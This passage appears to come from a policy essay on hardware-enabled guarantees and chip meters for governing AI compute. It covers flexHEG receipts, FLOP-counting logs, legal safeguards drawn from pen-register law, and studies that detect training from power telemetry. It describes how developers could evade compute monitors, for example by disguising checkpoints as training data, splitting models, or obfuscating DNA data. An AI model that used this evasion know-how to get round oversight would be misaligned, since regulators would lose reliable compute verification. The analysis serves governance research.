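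In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that a version of flexHEG using firmware or add-on parts could be in use within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. Building flexHEG into accelerators, and waiting for older chips to drop out of leading AI work, would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer started. They wanted the system ready by 2027, before companies finished the largest data centres then planned. The prototype they describe measures power use in fine detail but nothing else, so it observes far less than the full design would.

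### How a detailed record becomes a short answer

Guarantee processors keep signed records, called *receipts*, of which data a chip processed and how. Other guarantee processors can combine these receipts and remove detail. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, three devices contribute X, Y and Z FLOP to a result. A processor could combine their receipts into one that gives the sum, then replace the sum with a statement that the result took "less than L FLOP". The regulator would receive only that signed statement.

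The same approach can show that something did not happen. A developer could produce receipts for all the work its chips had done, including records of idle time, and show that these accounted for the data centre's whole capacity. If none of the receipts belonged to a run above the threshold, there would be no computing power left over for a hidden one.

Limited disclosure can also protect both sides of a test. Suppose a government laboratory has secret questions about biological weapons and a company has a secret model. Each encrypts its part so that only the device can read it. The device then runs the test and releases only a pass or a fail. Developers have already built a prototype of such a test using chips' existing security features.

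This works only if the rule is precise enough for a device to apply. A limit of "fewer than 10²⁶ operations" is easy to define that precisely, but it may be impossible to do the same for "safe". When the device cannot work out the answer, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a human examiner could study the detailed receipts in a controlled room and take away only what he or she could remember. This would expose much more than a signed yes or no, so flexHEG's privacy would vary by rule and might be worst for the vaguest rules.

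### Counting the operations behind one model

Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer with its own data centre could claim to use 80% of its chips for inference while all of them were working on a single training run. They propose giving each piece of data a count that travels with it from chip to chip.

Before the work starts, the developer declares which chips will send data to which. The guarantee processors use this plan to set up encrypted connections. They can look up the other chips' keys in a table on the device, or they can request them from an outside authority, which would then have a record of the cluster's layout. The count itself proceeds as follows:

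1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory.
2. Each interlock generates a new session number for its chip and sets the count to zero. It then tracks the chip's operations, for example from the chip's own counters or from the instructions it runs.
3. When a chip sends data, the interlock attaches a log of every session that could have contributed to that data, with the count for each.
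4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. When a result leaves the cluster, it can carry a signed certificate that contains the log.

Petrie and Aarne use a small example to explain why the log must list sessions separately. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back.

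| Event | Log on chip A | Log on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The final log correctly adds up to 3,000. With only a running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and counted its first batch of work twice. For a cluster of a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes, small compared with the gigabytes the chips exchange anyway.

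The method can miss some work. If a chip generates many practice examples for a model and discards the bad ones without sending them anywhere, the operations that produced them may never appear in another chip's log. This gap could grow as developers put more computation into reinforcement learning.

A developer could also try to restart the count by stopping just below the limit, saving the partly trained model, and bringing it back into the cluster disguised as ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock records the amount of incoming data and its hash. An auditor can then inspect samples of the data, confirm that people produced it, and sign the same hash.

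Alternatively, the rules could require the developer to show that the hash had existed for, say, three months before the data entered the cluster. Nobody would then need to read the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by restarting if each run stopped at 10²⁶. The delay would be awkward for an honest developer with fresh data, who might prefer the auditor.

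So even a rule about quantity can lead to someone reading the training data. A limit on model size could also become a reason to check who is using the model. Developers could get around the limit by combining several smaller models into one system, with each answering different kinds of question. To stop a developer from secretly passing questions between models, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device might require a verified connection to an individual human user.

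The certificate that leaves the cluster in step 5 is also more detailed than the final answer needs. It includes the log so that someone can combine several results later without double counting. The log's random session numbers do not name customers, but it would show how many chips took part and how much work each did. A device that the regulator trusts would have to reduce the certificate to "fewer than 10²⁶" before release, and someone would have to keep the detailed log in case the developer built on that model later.

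### When the device needs only a new rule

The main objection to flexHEG is that it would already have access to the content of workloads, and getting that access is the hard part of enforcing a content rule. A government that wanted to stop companies from training models on certain political writings would need new software and enough approvals to install it, but no new chips. Petrie and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse", and that whoever sets the rules could gain great power over the devices with very few resources. If a device can check a claim on its own, it can probably also refuse to run a workload that fails the check. To enforce rules about customers, the device could require an operating licence, which the authority could refuse to particular companies.

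Part of their reply is that the design would be open, so anyone could examine the hardware and software for hidden functions. Publication alone may not be enough, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of putting deliberate weaknesses into published encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival states could develop the design together and justify each choice to one another. They could also test and photograph one in every 1,000 finished devices to check that the factory had followed the design. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be:

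1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 100 altered devices, the chance falls below 10%. Sampling is therefore better at preventing a large secret training run, which would need many altered devices, than at preventing the theft of a model, which might take only one. Aarne and Petrie would add other measures, such as distributing devices at random so that a spy could not predict who would receive the altered ones.

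The designers also rule out hidden surveillance. According to the 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues, a device would never send information to an authority without the owner's permission and review. It could run in a data centre with no outside connection, where staff would carry updates in and signed claims out. In the workshop talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) divided control between the owner and the government. The owner should be able to trust that the device will never become a tool for covert surveillance, whatever happens to its firmware later. The government should be able to block certain computations, but only under policies it has disclosed. The device would accept new rules only with the approval of named parties, which might include several rival states.

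Finally, the designers argue that the likely alternative is worse. A government that considered AI as dangerous as nuclear technology would want to control it anyway, and could limit chip sales to licensed cloud companies and order them to watch their customers. FlexHEG would let companies prove they had followed the rules without exposing everything else. It would also apply only to powerful chips in data centres, not personal computers, which would limit its use against ordinary political activity.

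These replies deal fairly well with secret misuse. They are weaker against a rule that a government announces openly and the other parties approve, because the device would then enforce it as intended. The designers want flexHEG to make some approved content rules possible, such as one on biological weapons.

Setting up the devices only to verify claims, with no power to block anything, would help somewhat, but Petrie and colleagues note that a government could still compel owners to produce the claims. Dalrymple's promise about future firmware is also hard to keep, because it would require permanent restrictions on what an update could do. The 2025 report he co-wrote says such restrictions are probably infeasible in early versions.

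The comparison with watchful cloud companies depends on what a government would otherwise do. FlexHEG could be an improvement if the government would otherwise have monitored every customer, but it would give a government that would have settled for daily operation counts a new ability to check content.

### A later demand to report biological training data

Suppose a government has used one of the two systems for some years to find training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It now wants a report of any run trained on biological data. The former US order had a similar rule, and Dalrymple mentions such data as a possible trigger for a compulsory safety test.

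A meter that only counts operations could not distinguish biological runs from others, because a typical language model uses the same number of operations to process a thousand units of DNA sequence as a thousand units of English. The government could order new chips whose meters can read the data, but that would take years. More likely, it would require developers to declare their biological runs and check the declarations through documents, inspections and whistleblowers. The meter might help a little by showing that a company's chips had done much more work than its declared runs required.

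FlexHEG would have the necessary access, but someone would first have to write a definition of biological data that a program could apply. A database of virus genomes clearly qualifies. A collection of web pages probably also contains some gene sequences, and if any amount counted, nearly every large language model would need a report.

The device would then need a way to recognize the data. Receipts can include hashes of everything a developer used, but a list of hashes for biological datasets would be easy to evade, since changing one letter in a file changes its hash. In the basic method that Petrie and colleagues describe, the developer instead proves that all its training data came from datasets that auditors have examined, and any run with other data remains unverified. This is much harder to evade, but somebody has to audit every dataset that an honest developer might want to use.

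A program on the device could instead scan the training text as it arrived. The volume would be manageable. Fifteen trillion units of text, at four bytes each, come to 60 terabytes. Over a 90-day run, that is about 7.7 megabytes a second for the whole cluster, or roughly 240 bytes a second for each of 32,000 chips. Recognizing the content would be harder, because a developer could replace the four letters of DNA with other symbols and train on the disguised version.

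Petrie and Aarne allow four person-years for developing basic automated checks and at least ten for exploring more sophisticated ones. Even the larger figure is small compared with the effort of designing and installing new chips.

| | Meter limited to operation counts | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Access to training data | None | Already present |
| How to identify biological data | Developers' declarations, documents and inspections | A list of audited datasets or a scanning program |
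| Change to the chips | New hardware, if the chip is to do the check | A software update that the named parties approve |
| What the regulator receives | A declaration that the meter cannot confirm | A signed yes or no for each run |

The signed answer would keep the weights and training data private. But once the regulator matched the signatures to an ownership register, it would have a list of companies that train models on biological data. Limited disclosure could not prevent this, because the new rule was meant to produce that list.

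## The case that technical limits cannot hold without law, or at all

FlexHEG and the aggregate-only meter both rely on engineering to restrain a later government. Some critics who doubt that engineering can do this oppose all controls on AI chips, however little the controls observe. Others would accept a chip meter, but only under a law that specifies what officials may do with it.

### Rejecting the controls whatever they observe

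In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024), Jai Vipra, a fellow at the Brazilian law school FGV Direito Rio, discusses mechanisms that let a third party monitor how much and what kind of work a chip does, and shut the chip down remotely. Vipra argues that these controls would do harm even if they protected privacy and data security.

One of Vipra's objections is function creep. For example, police forces may adopt facial recognition to find missing children and soon use it for mass surveillance. Vipra expects that a government with effective chip controls could act against any computing it found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies that compete with those it favours.

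Companies could misuse the controls too. Temporary licences would let a chip's supplier decide how buyers use hardware they have already paid for. Vipra compares these licences to digital rights management, the software locks on films and music that tied customers to particular sellers and concentrated markets. Chip designers with similar powers could make it harder for new AI companies to compete.

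Vipra also objects on behalf of other countries. All the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology at some point, so the United States could impose controls as a condition of export without other countries' agreement. Other governments could not confirm that it wasn't making unmonitored chips for itself or keeping secret access to theirs. CNAS had suggested that on-chip mechanisms could make new international agreements possible by giving states a trustworthy way to verify compliance. Vipra replies that states need some trust in each other before they can reach an agreement.

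Countries that distrust the controls would have a reason to build their own chips. Vipra points to China's progress under US export restrictions, and to Indian, Chinese and European support for RISC-V, an open standard for chip design that reduces dependence on companies such as Arm and Intel. The controls might then no longer restrict the countries they were aimed at, but still apply to everyone else.

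Only the objection about function creep depends much on what the meter can observe, and Vipra's example of facial recognition does not fit a simple counter. A facial-recognition system already records faces, so the police can search for different people without buying new cameras, but a government that wanted to use an operation counter to police training data would have to replace the chips. Vipra does not discuss aggregate-only meters separately, and the article does not show that a meter without access to content is as easy to extend to content rules as one with access.

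The objection is much stronger for customer rules, which officials can enforce through operating licences regardless of what the meter records. A meter that only reports would avoid this problem, but other countries still could not check whether the United States had declared all its chips. The FlexHEG design calls for testing a sample of finished devices, but inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about.

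It is harder to judge whether meters would push countries into making their own chips. China's progress followed restrictions on sales, so it does not show how much difference a meter would make. If meters led to the narrower export restrictions that CNAS hoped for, countries could have less incentive to make their own. But a buyer who fears a remote shutdown may avoid American chips even when they are available.

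### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Chinese officials raised that fear in the summer of 2025. The country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and claimed that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in the company's chips. The complaint was not about counting operations. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., publicly denied the claim, as MLex reported in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

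In that statement, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Reber also argued that chips should never have such features, because hackers or hostile states could exploit any built-in means of disabling a chip. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 and that gave the government access through a store of keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made users trust it less.

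Reber's argument applies mainly to the power to stop chips by withholding licences. If every chip needs a regular licence, an attacker who blocks renewals could halt many data centres at once. An attacker who took over a meter that can only report a total could do far less damage. The Clipper chip is also an imperfect comparison because it gave officials a way to read encrypted messages, whereas a count contains no messages. Reber supports performance monitoring with the customer's knowledge and consent, but he does not discuss a legal duty to report totals. A compulsory meter could disclose everything it sends and still not meet his condition of consent.

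Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since customers abroad may choose another supplier if they think Washington can switch off Nvidia's chips. That interest does not make the security argument wrong. Nvidia has also changed its practice since the statement by introducing Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software for data centres.

### Limiting the purpose and limiting the data

People who would accept a meter under strict laws can draw on two principles in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Purpose limitation*, in Article 5(1)(b), requires an organisation to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. *Data minimization*, in Article 5(1)(c), requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes. A company's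 total of chip operations would not usually count as personal data, but a law on chip meters could adopt both principles.

Data minimization alone does not prevent new uses, since even a daily operation count could be useful to a tax authority. How much data the principle allows also depends on the meter's purpose. A regulator does not need to read training data to find training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but if the legislature changes the purpose to "preventing dangerous AI", officials can argue that reading the data has become necessary.

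If purpose limitation were the only safeguard, a regulator might hold a detailed record of every workload and promise to use it only for checking the threshold. A later government could repeal that promise and use the record for something else, an official could break the promise, and a thief could steal the record. The GDPR itself allows a national or EU law to authorize a new purpose if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, such as security.

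### Thirty years of a legal duty to filter

US law on *pen registers*, devices that record the numbers dialled from a telephone, combines a legal limit with an instruction about technology. In 1979, the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches does not cover dialled numbers. Congress began requiring a court order in 1986, but made the order easy to obtain. Under the U.S. Code chapter *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2024), a government attorney certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation, and the court must then approve the request. Listening to a call requires much stronger grounds.

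In *In Re US* (2006), Judge Smith, a federal magistrate in Houston, wrote that pen registers could not capture the content of calls when Congress passed the 1986 law. But in *Government's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Requests for Authorization* (2007), federal prosecutors Mauskopf, Davis and Klugman explained that government technicians could modify the older devices to record voices, while the newer ones, which telephone companies control, recognize only keypad tones.

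Those tones had meanwhile become more revealing, because people had started using their keypads to enter bank account numbers, passwords and prescription numbers after a call connected. A device that recorded every tone would collect these too, without any change to its design. In Surden's terms, the old protection was partly latent, because it depended on how people happened to use their telephones.

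Senator Patrick Leahy raised this problem with FBI director Louis Freeh before Congress updated the law in 1994. Freeh replied that he did not want people's banking details and would accept "technological blocks" to keep them out. Congress then added section 3121(c), which required agencies to use "technology reasonably available" to them to limit pen registers to recording dialling and signalling information.

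Such a filter is difficult to build because investigators have a legitimate interest in some of the later digits. Someone with a calling card dials the card company and, once connected, enters the number of the person they want to reach. A pen register receives the same kind of tones for that number as for a bank password. In June 2000, the FBI told Leahy that its devices still worked as they had for decades and that no better way of restricting them had appeared.

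In 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act extended the law to the internet by adding "routing" and "addressing" information, which covers email and internet addresses, and made a single order valid across the country. Leahy wanted Congress to define the new terms, but the administration refused and agreed only to state explicitly that the "contents" of communications were excluded. It also rejected his proposal that judges examine the facts behind a request. He still supported the bill, and the Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1 just over six weeks after the September 11 attacks, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 107th Congress*.

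The act did add a check on the equipment. An agency that installs its own device on a public provider's data network must record who installed it, who used it, how they configured it and any later changes. Within 30 days after the order ends, the agency must give the court this record and everything the device collected. A law on chip meters could require a similar record of every change to what a meter reads.

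The filter for later digits never became available. In 2006, prosecutors told Judge Smith that no available technology could reliably separate telephone numbers from content, so they asked to collect every digit and promised not to use the content in their investigation. Smith refused, and other courts made similar decisions in criminal cases.

In their 2007 brief, Mauskopf and colleagues called section 3121(c) a "safe harbor". They argued that an agency could lawfully collect content if it used the available technology and that technology could not keep the content out. On this reading, an agency lost nothing if nobody developed a filter. The statute's criminal penalty, up to a year in prison, adds little incentive to filter, because it applies to using a pen register without an order but not to using one without a filter. The FBI's *Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide* (2011) likewise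 told agents that they might incidentally collect some content despite using the available technology.

The government eventually won this argument in intelligence cases. Congress had told agencies in 1994 to use a filter if one was available. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review found in *In re Certified Question of Law* (2016) that there was still no such filter, and that without one investigators could collect all the digits, provided they made no investigative use of the content.

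The technical duty may have worked better for other kinds of content. Mauskopf and colleagues credited the available technology with keeping voices out of the records. They also acknowledged that investigators could usually separate an email's address from its message, and therefore had to. But the courts that protected callers' later digits relied heavily on the words Leahy had obtained in 2001, which excluded content whether or not a filter existed.

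A chip law could avoid part of this problem by making the technical limit a condition of using the meter. It could forbid the regulator to install a meter with any connection to training data, and require an independent laboratory to check the design, instead of telling the regulator to use any filter that is reasonably available. The regulator then could not install a meter unless engineers were able to build one that met the condition.

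### When an agency exceeds the legal limit

The pen-register law later supported surveillance on a far larger scale. Congress had created a version for foreign intelligence in 1998 that borrowed the criminal statute's definition of a pen register, so the 2001 amendment widened both. In an *Opinion and Order* for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, Judge Kollar-Kotelly held that the intelligence version allowed the NSA to collect internet metadata (information about a message, such as its sender and recipient) in bulk. She accepted that this would include the metadata of people in the United States whom the FBI was not investigating.

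The court's orders restricted the NSA to certain categories of metadata, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Bates, J.) (July 2010)* notes. But in a later *Memorandum Opinion*, Judge Bates recorded the government's admission that the agency had continuously exceeded the authorized scope during the years of collection. He still granted part of the government's request to collect more metadata and use what it already had.

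Equipment that could not record the forbidden categories would have prevented that breach, even if nobody outside the agency had been watching. It would not have prevented the move from individual suspects to bulk collection, which applied the same kind of reading to many more people. Lowering the reporting threshold would extend a chip meter's reach in the same way.

### Why repeal is harder when the chips must change too

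Relying on law has a weakness, because a legislature can repeal any law it passes. Advocates of legal limits can reply that repeal at least happens in public. Leahy could not stop the government from extending the pen-register law, but because the extension required new legislation, he was able to negotiate the exclusion of content. When the NSA breached its orders, nobody outside the secret system had a similar chance to negotiate.

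An expiry date can strengthen a legal limit because the power lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it. The PATRIOT Act put a four-year expiry date on some of its powers, but not on the pen-register changes. Leahy thought officials would use a power more carefully if they had to ask for it again.

If the limit exists in both law and hardware, a government that wanted to use an operation counter to inspect training data would have to change the law and also get new chips designed, manufactured and installed. Requiring both decisions protects less than two independent obstacles would, because the same crisis can make both more likely.

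Some invented figures illustrate the problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious crisis during a government's term. Each decision has a 90% chance of approval in a crisis and a 10% chance otherwise. The chance that a single decision goes through is:

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 18%

If the government needs both decisions, the chance is:

(0.1 × 0.9²) + (0.9 × 0.1²) = 9%

The additional decision halves the risk. If the two decisions were independent, each with an 18% chance, the risk would fall to about 3%.

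This calculation leaves out the years it would take to make new chips. Within weeks of an attack, the Senate voted to widen the pen-register law, but public fear might fade before new hardware was ready. FlexHEG would offer much less of this protection, since many new rules would need only a software update.

Legal and hardware limits can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. A legal limit can forbid the tax authority from using the operation counts or require the regulator to delete them after thirty days, neither of which a counter can do. A hardware limit can stop an agency from secretly collecting data that the law forbids it to collect. A customer rule, however, may need only a change in the law.

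## What aggregate readings reveal about a workload

A meter without access to a customer's data may still produce readings that reveal what the customer is doing. In Surden's terms, this part of the protection is latent, because it lasts only until people learn to interpret the readings. Several groups of researchers have tried, and with frequent readings they can usually recognize training, but none has worked out what a model's training data was about.

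### Recognizing training from power and memory

One of these experiments used counters that recent Nvidia chips already have. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects similar readings.

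Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, ranging from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200, a data-centre accelerator. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 ran inference, and 185 did something else, such as scientific simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. For each 30-second stretch, they calculated 166 features, including the average power, how much it varied, and whether it rose and fell in a regular cycle. They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether the chip was training a model.

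The classifier was correct 98.2% of the time on runs that weren't used to build it, and almost as often with only five seconds of readings. A regulator would not need sample recordings from every kind of chip. When Rahman and Tajdari built the classifier without data from one chip model and then tested it on that model, accuracy on ordinary work was at least 99.4%. Deliberate disguise lowers accuracy, and in the hardest tests the classifier recognized only 43% to 87% of the disguised training.

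A probe outside the chip can do about as well. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer accelerator than the H100, and measured the current ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time.

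The probe could not detect a steady current, so the classifier had no measure of the chip's total energy use. It relied entirely on how the current changed within those five seconds, and a daily energy total does not record those changes.

Both experiments used far fewer chips than a leading developer's cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight together, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. In Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings, the models processed prompts but did not write replies. Writing replies uses the chip differently, so their 97% figure might not apply to a working chatbot.

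### Why training has a rhythm

When a model answers a question, the chip performs *forward passes*, which put data through the model to get an output. Training adds a *backward pass*, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error in the output, and an *optimizer update*, which adjusts the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as just processing it. Training also needs more memory, because the chip has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass and usually several extra numbers for each weight.

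A chip could use the same extra energy by processing three times as much text, so the extra energy alone does not identify training. The timing of power use is more informative. The forward and backward passes are mostly arithmetic, so power stays high. The optimizer update does little arithmetic for each number it reads, so the chip spends much of that stage waiting for memory and draws less power. This dip recurs with every optimizer update, a step that inference does not have. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the dip did the most to make training recognizable.

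When many chips train one model, their power use follows another regular cycle, because the chips have to exchange results before the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites measurements in which power drops by about 30% during the exchange and the whole cycle takes about a second.

This cycle remains visible in the total power draw of all the chips because they pause together. If the power draw of 10,000 chips rises and falls in step, the combined swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel, so their combined swing is only about 100 times that of one chip (the square root of 10,000). A large training run can therefore be easier to pick out in the building's total power draw than in that of a single chip.

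### A power meter for the whole data centre

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether one meter on a data centre's power supply would be enough to detect a large training run. They had no recordings from such a meter, so they used simulated ones. In the main simulation, either one large training run or an inference service made up 90% of the AI load, and several smaller training jobs ran in the background in both cases. Software searched each five-minute recording for a power cycle that repeated about once a second, allowing for drift in the cycle's speed. It detected at least 96% of the large training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and gave false alarms on 1% of the recordings without a large run.

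These results required a fairly fast meter, as the simulated detection rates show:

| Meter setting | Large training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly all |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every two seconds, no averaging | No better than chance |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over half a second | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over one second | 32% |

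Averaging over a full second removes a one-second cycle because every reading then includes a whole high phase and a whole low phase.

Rahman and Tajdari also sampled once a second and still reached 98.2%. But each sample included nine readings from each chip, so their classifier could use memory and data traffic as well as power. A limit on how often a meter reports will therefore protect less if each report contains several kinds of reading.

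The simulation is weaker evidence than a recording from a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half on published measurements, but they built the inference half themselves and have not compared it with real power data. They also point out that their software detects a regular cycle, which is not proof of training, because running inference on a large batch of documents can produce a similar cycle, and so can a chip's own power management.

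### From the kind of work to its content

A regulator enforcing a rule against undeclared training needs to know only what kind of work a chip is doing. Enforcing many content rules would require more information, such as the type of model or the subject of its data.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 labelled training jobs from a university cluster in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. The jobs used 26 network architectures (arrangements of a model's calculations) for images, language or graphs (data about connected things). Seven sensors reported each chip's activity, memory, temperature and power about nine times a second. The best classifier identified the right architecture 93% of the time from one minute of readings, using 28 numbers that described how the sensor readings rose and fell together. Accuracy on new jobs may be lower, because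 many jobs ran on several chips, and recordings from the same job may have been in both the training set and the test set, which would have made the test easier.

A model's architecture can hint at its subject. Two of the graph networks, SchNet and DimeNet, were designed to predict the properties of molecules, so a regulator who recognized one could guess that the user was doing chemistry. But these two accounted for only 72 of the 3,430 jobs, and the 93% average is weak evidence of how reliably the classifier could identify them. Large language models also have much more similar architectures, whatever their subject. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022) lists identifying policy violations among the original intended uses of the MIT recordings, along with saving energy and improving scheduling.

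None of these experiments identified what the training data was about, which dataset it came from or who the customer was. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) described a similar limit for cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They thought basic usage data could probably show a workload's type and how much computation it used, but that cloud companies could not check what data a developer had trained on without access to the customer's code and data.

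But the experiments did not test whether such facts could be recovered from the readings, so they do not rule it out. Multiplying different numbers takes slightly different amounts of energy, even when the number of operations is the same, so training on gene sequences could in principle use a different amount of power than training on English. Nobody has shown that a chip meter could detect that difference. However, Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a network's architecture and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text.

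### Whisper Leak

Encrypted traffic between a chatbot and its user provides the clearest demonstration that a topic can leak even when the content is unreadable. An internet provider cannot read an encrypted reply, but it can record the size and arrival time of each packet of data. Chatbots usually send a reply in pieces, often one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Encryption adds a fixed amount to the size of each piece, so a longer token produces a larger packet.

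In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft used this to recognize conversations about one topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 language models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the packets from 80 versions of the question and tested them on the other 20.

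For 17 of the 28 models, McDonald and Bar Or estimated that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with practically no false alarms, even with 10,000 other conversations for each one. They extrapolated this from a much smaller test, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on real traffic. The classifiers could also recognize only the topic they were trained to detect, though that might still be enough for a government with a list of forbidden topics.

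The method needs the size and time of every packet in a single conversation. The sizes carried most of the information, and timing alone worked much less well for most models. In simulation, putting five tokens in each packet removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini remained almost as exposed. Some services that already grouped tokens leaked more than the simulation suggested.

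A chip meter that recorded total traffic once a second would reveal much less about any one conversation, especially since accelerators usually process many users' requests together, so each reading would mix pieces of several conversations. A total can still be revealing when it covers a single reply. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who estimated a reply's length from the total time it took, and from that inferred which language a model was translating into. A total for thousands of unrelated replies reveals very little about any of them.

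### Sampling interval, pooling and rounding

How much a meter reveals about a workload depends partly on design choices that seem minor. Anyone who wants to limit observation has to specify what the meter measures, and also how often it reports, how many chips and jobs each reading combines, and how precise the reading is.

If an accelerator averages 500 watts over a day, a meter that reports only daily energy will show 12 kilowatt-hours, whether the chip drew a steady 500 watts or switched between 600 and 400 watts every half-second, as it might in training. Nine readings a second, or 777,600 a day, would make this switching easy to find. Frequent readings from household electricity meters can similarly reveal what a television is showing.

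None of the experiments used daily totals, and Rahman and Tajdari leave other sampling rates to future work. They found that measures without timing are a poor guide to whether a workload is training. In a test on an H100, they compared how many operations different workloads performed for each byte moved to or from memory. About 35% of 286 inference and other non-training configurations fell within the range typical of training. They had picked difficult cases, so the share might be lower in ordinary use.

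In the same test, the other 65% fell outside the training range. This is a concern for designers because two totals, one for operations and one for memory transfers, might rule out training for some workloads even if the meter reported them only once a day. Either total alone would reveal less.

A long series of daily totals could also help identify the kind of work the chips are doing. If 32,000 chips became busy on the same day and stayed equally busy for three months, including weekends, a regulator might suspect one large training run. A chatbot's workload is more likely to vary with the number of people using it. This would still be a guess, and the totals would not show what the work was about.

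The daily energy total has a different drawback in that it measures computation poorly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide behind a truthful energy reading. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage, where the chip stores the data and even the values it multiplies. In the worst case for an A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, the reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do over the whole period in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 100% because some formats run faster than others.) A real chip might not reach this upper limit, but their measurements showed that at least 41% was possible. A regulator enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would do better with a direct count of operations, reported just as rarely.

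Pooling readings protects anyone only if it combines unrelated work. A total for 32,000 chips that are training one model hides very little, because the chips are all doing the same thing. A total for all of a cloud company's customers hides what each of them did, but it also makes the meter less useful, because one large run again becomes hard to distinguish from many small ones. Pooling over time reduces the meter's usefulness less, since the largest runs last for months.

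Rounding is even easier. Each chip in the earlier example performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If the chip rounded this count to the nearest 10¹⁸ before reporting, it would send the number 35 instead of a 20-digit count. The error would be at most 1.4%, which hardly matters for a threshold of this kind, and a corrupted meter would have far fewer digits in which to hide a one-bit answer.

Adding random noise is less dependable than leaving detail out. After McDonald and Bar Or reported their findings, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random amounts of text to each packet. This made the classifiers less accurate, but patterns in timing and cumulative size remained. Making all packets the same size and sending them at fixed intervals would protect users better, though it would use more bandwidth and slow replies.

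How much a meter can reveal also depends on where it adds and rounds the readings. A chip's power sensor produces new values many times a second, even if the regulator receives only one total a day. If firmware adds them up, whoever controls the firmware could make the chip send the individual values instead. A circuit that keeps only the running total would make that much harder, because it would never store the individual values.

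### How false alarms lead to inspections

A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are forbidden training runs and the other 980 involve no training. At those rates, the classifier would flag about 20 training runs and 30 other jobs, so about 60% of its flags would be wrong.

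| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Other work | 30 | 950 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The classifier finds nearly all the forbidden runs, but 30 of its 50 alarms, or 60%, are false because there are 49 permitted jobs for every forbidden one. If 200 of the 1,000 jobs were forbidden, only about 11% of the alarms would be false with the same error rates. With 20 forbidden runs, the share of permitted jobs flagged would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.2% for nine in ten alarms to be correct.

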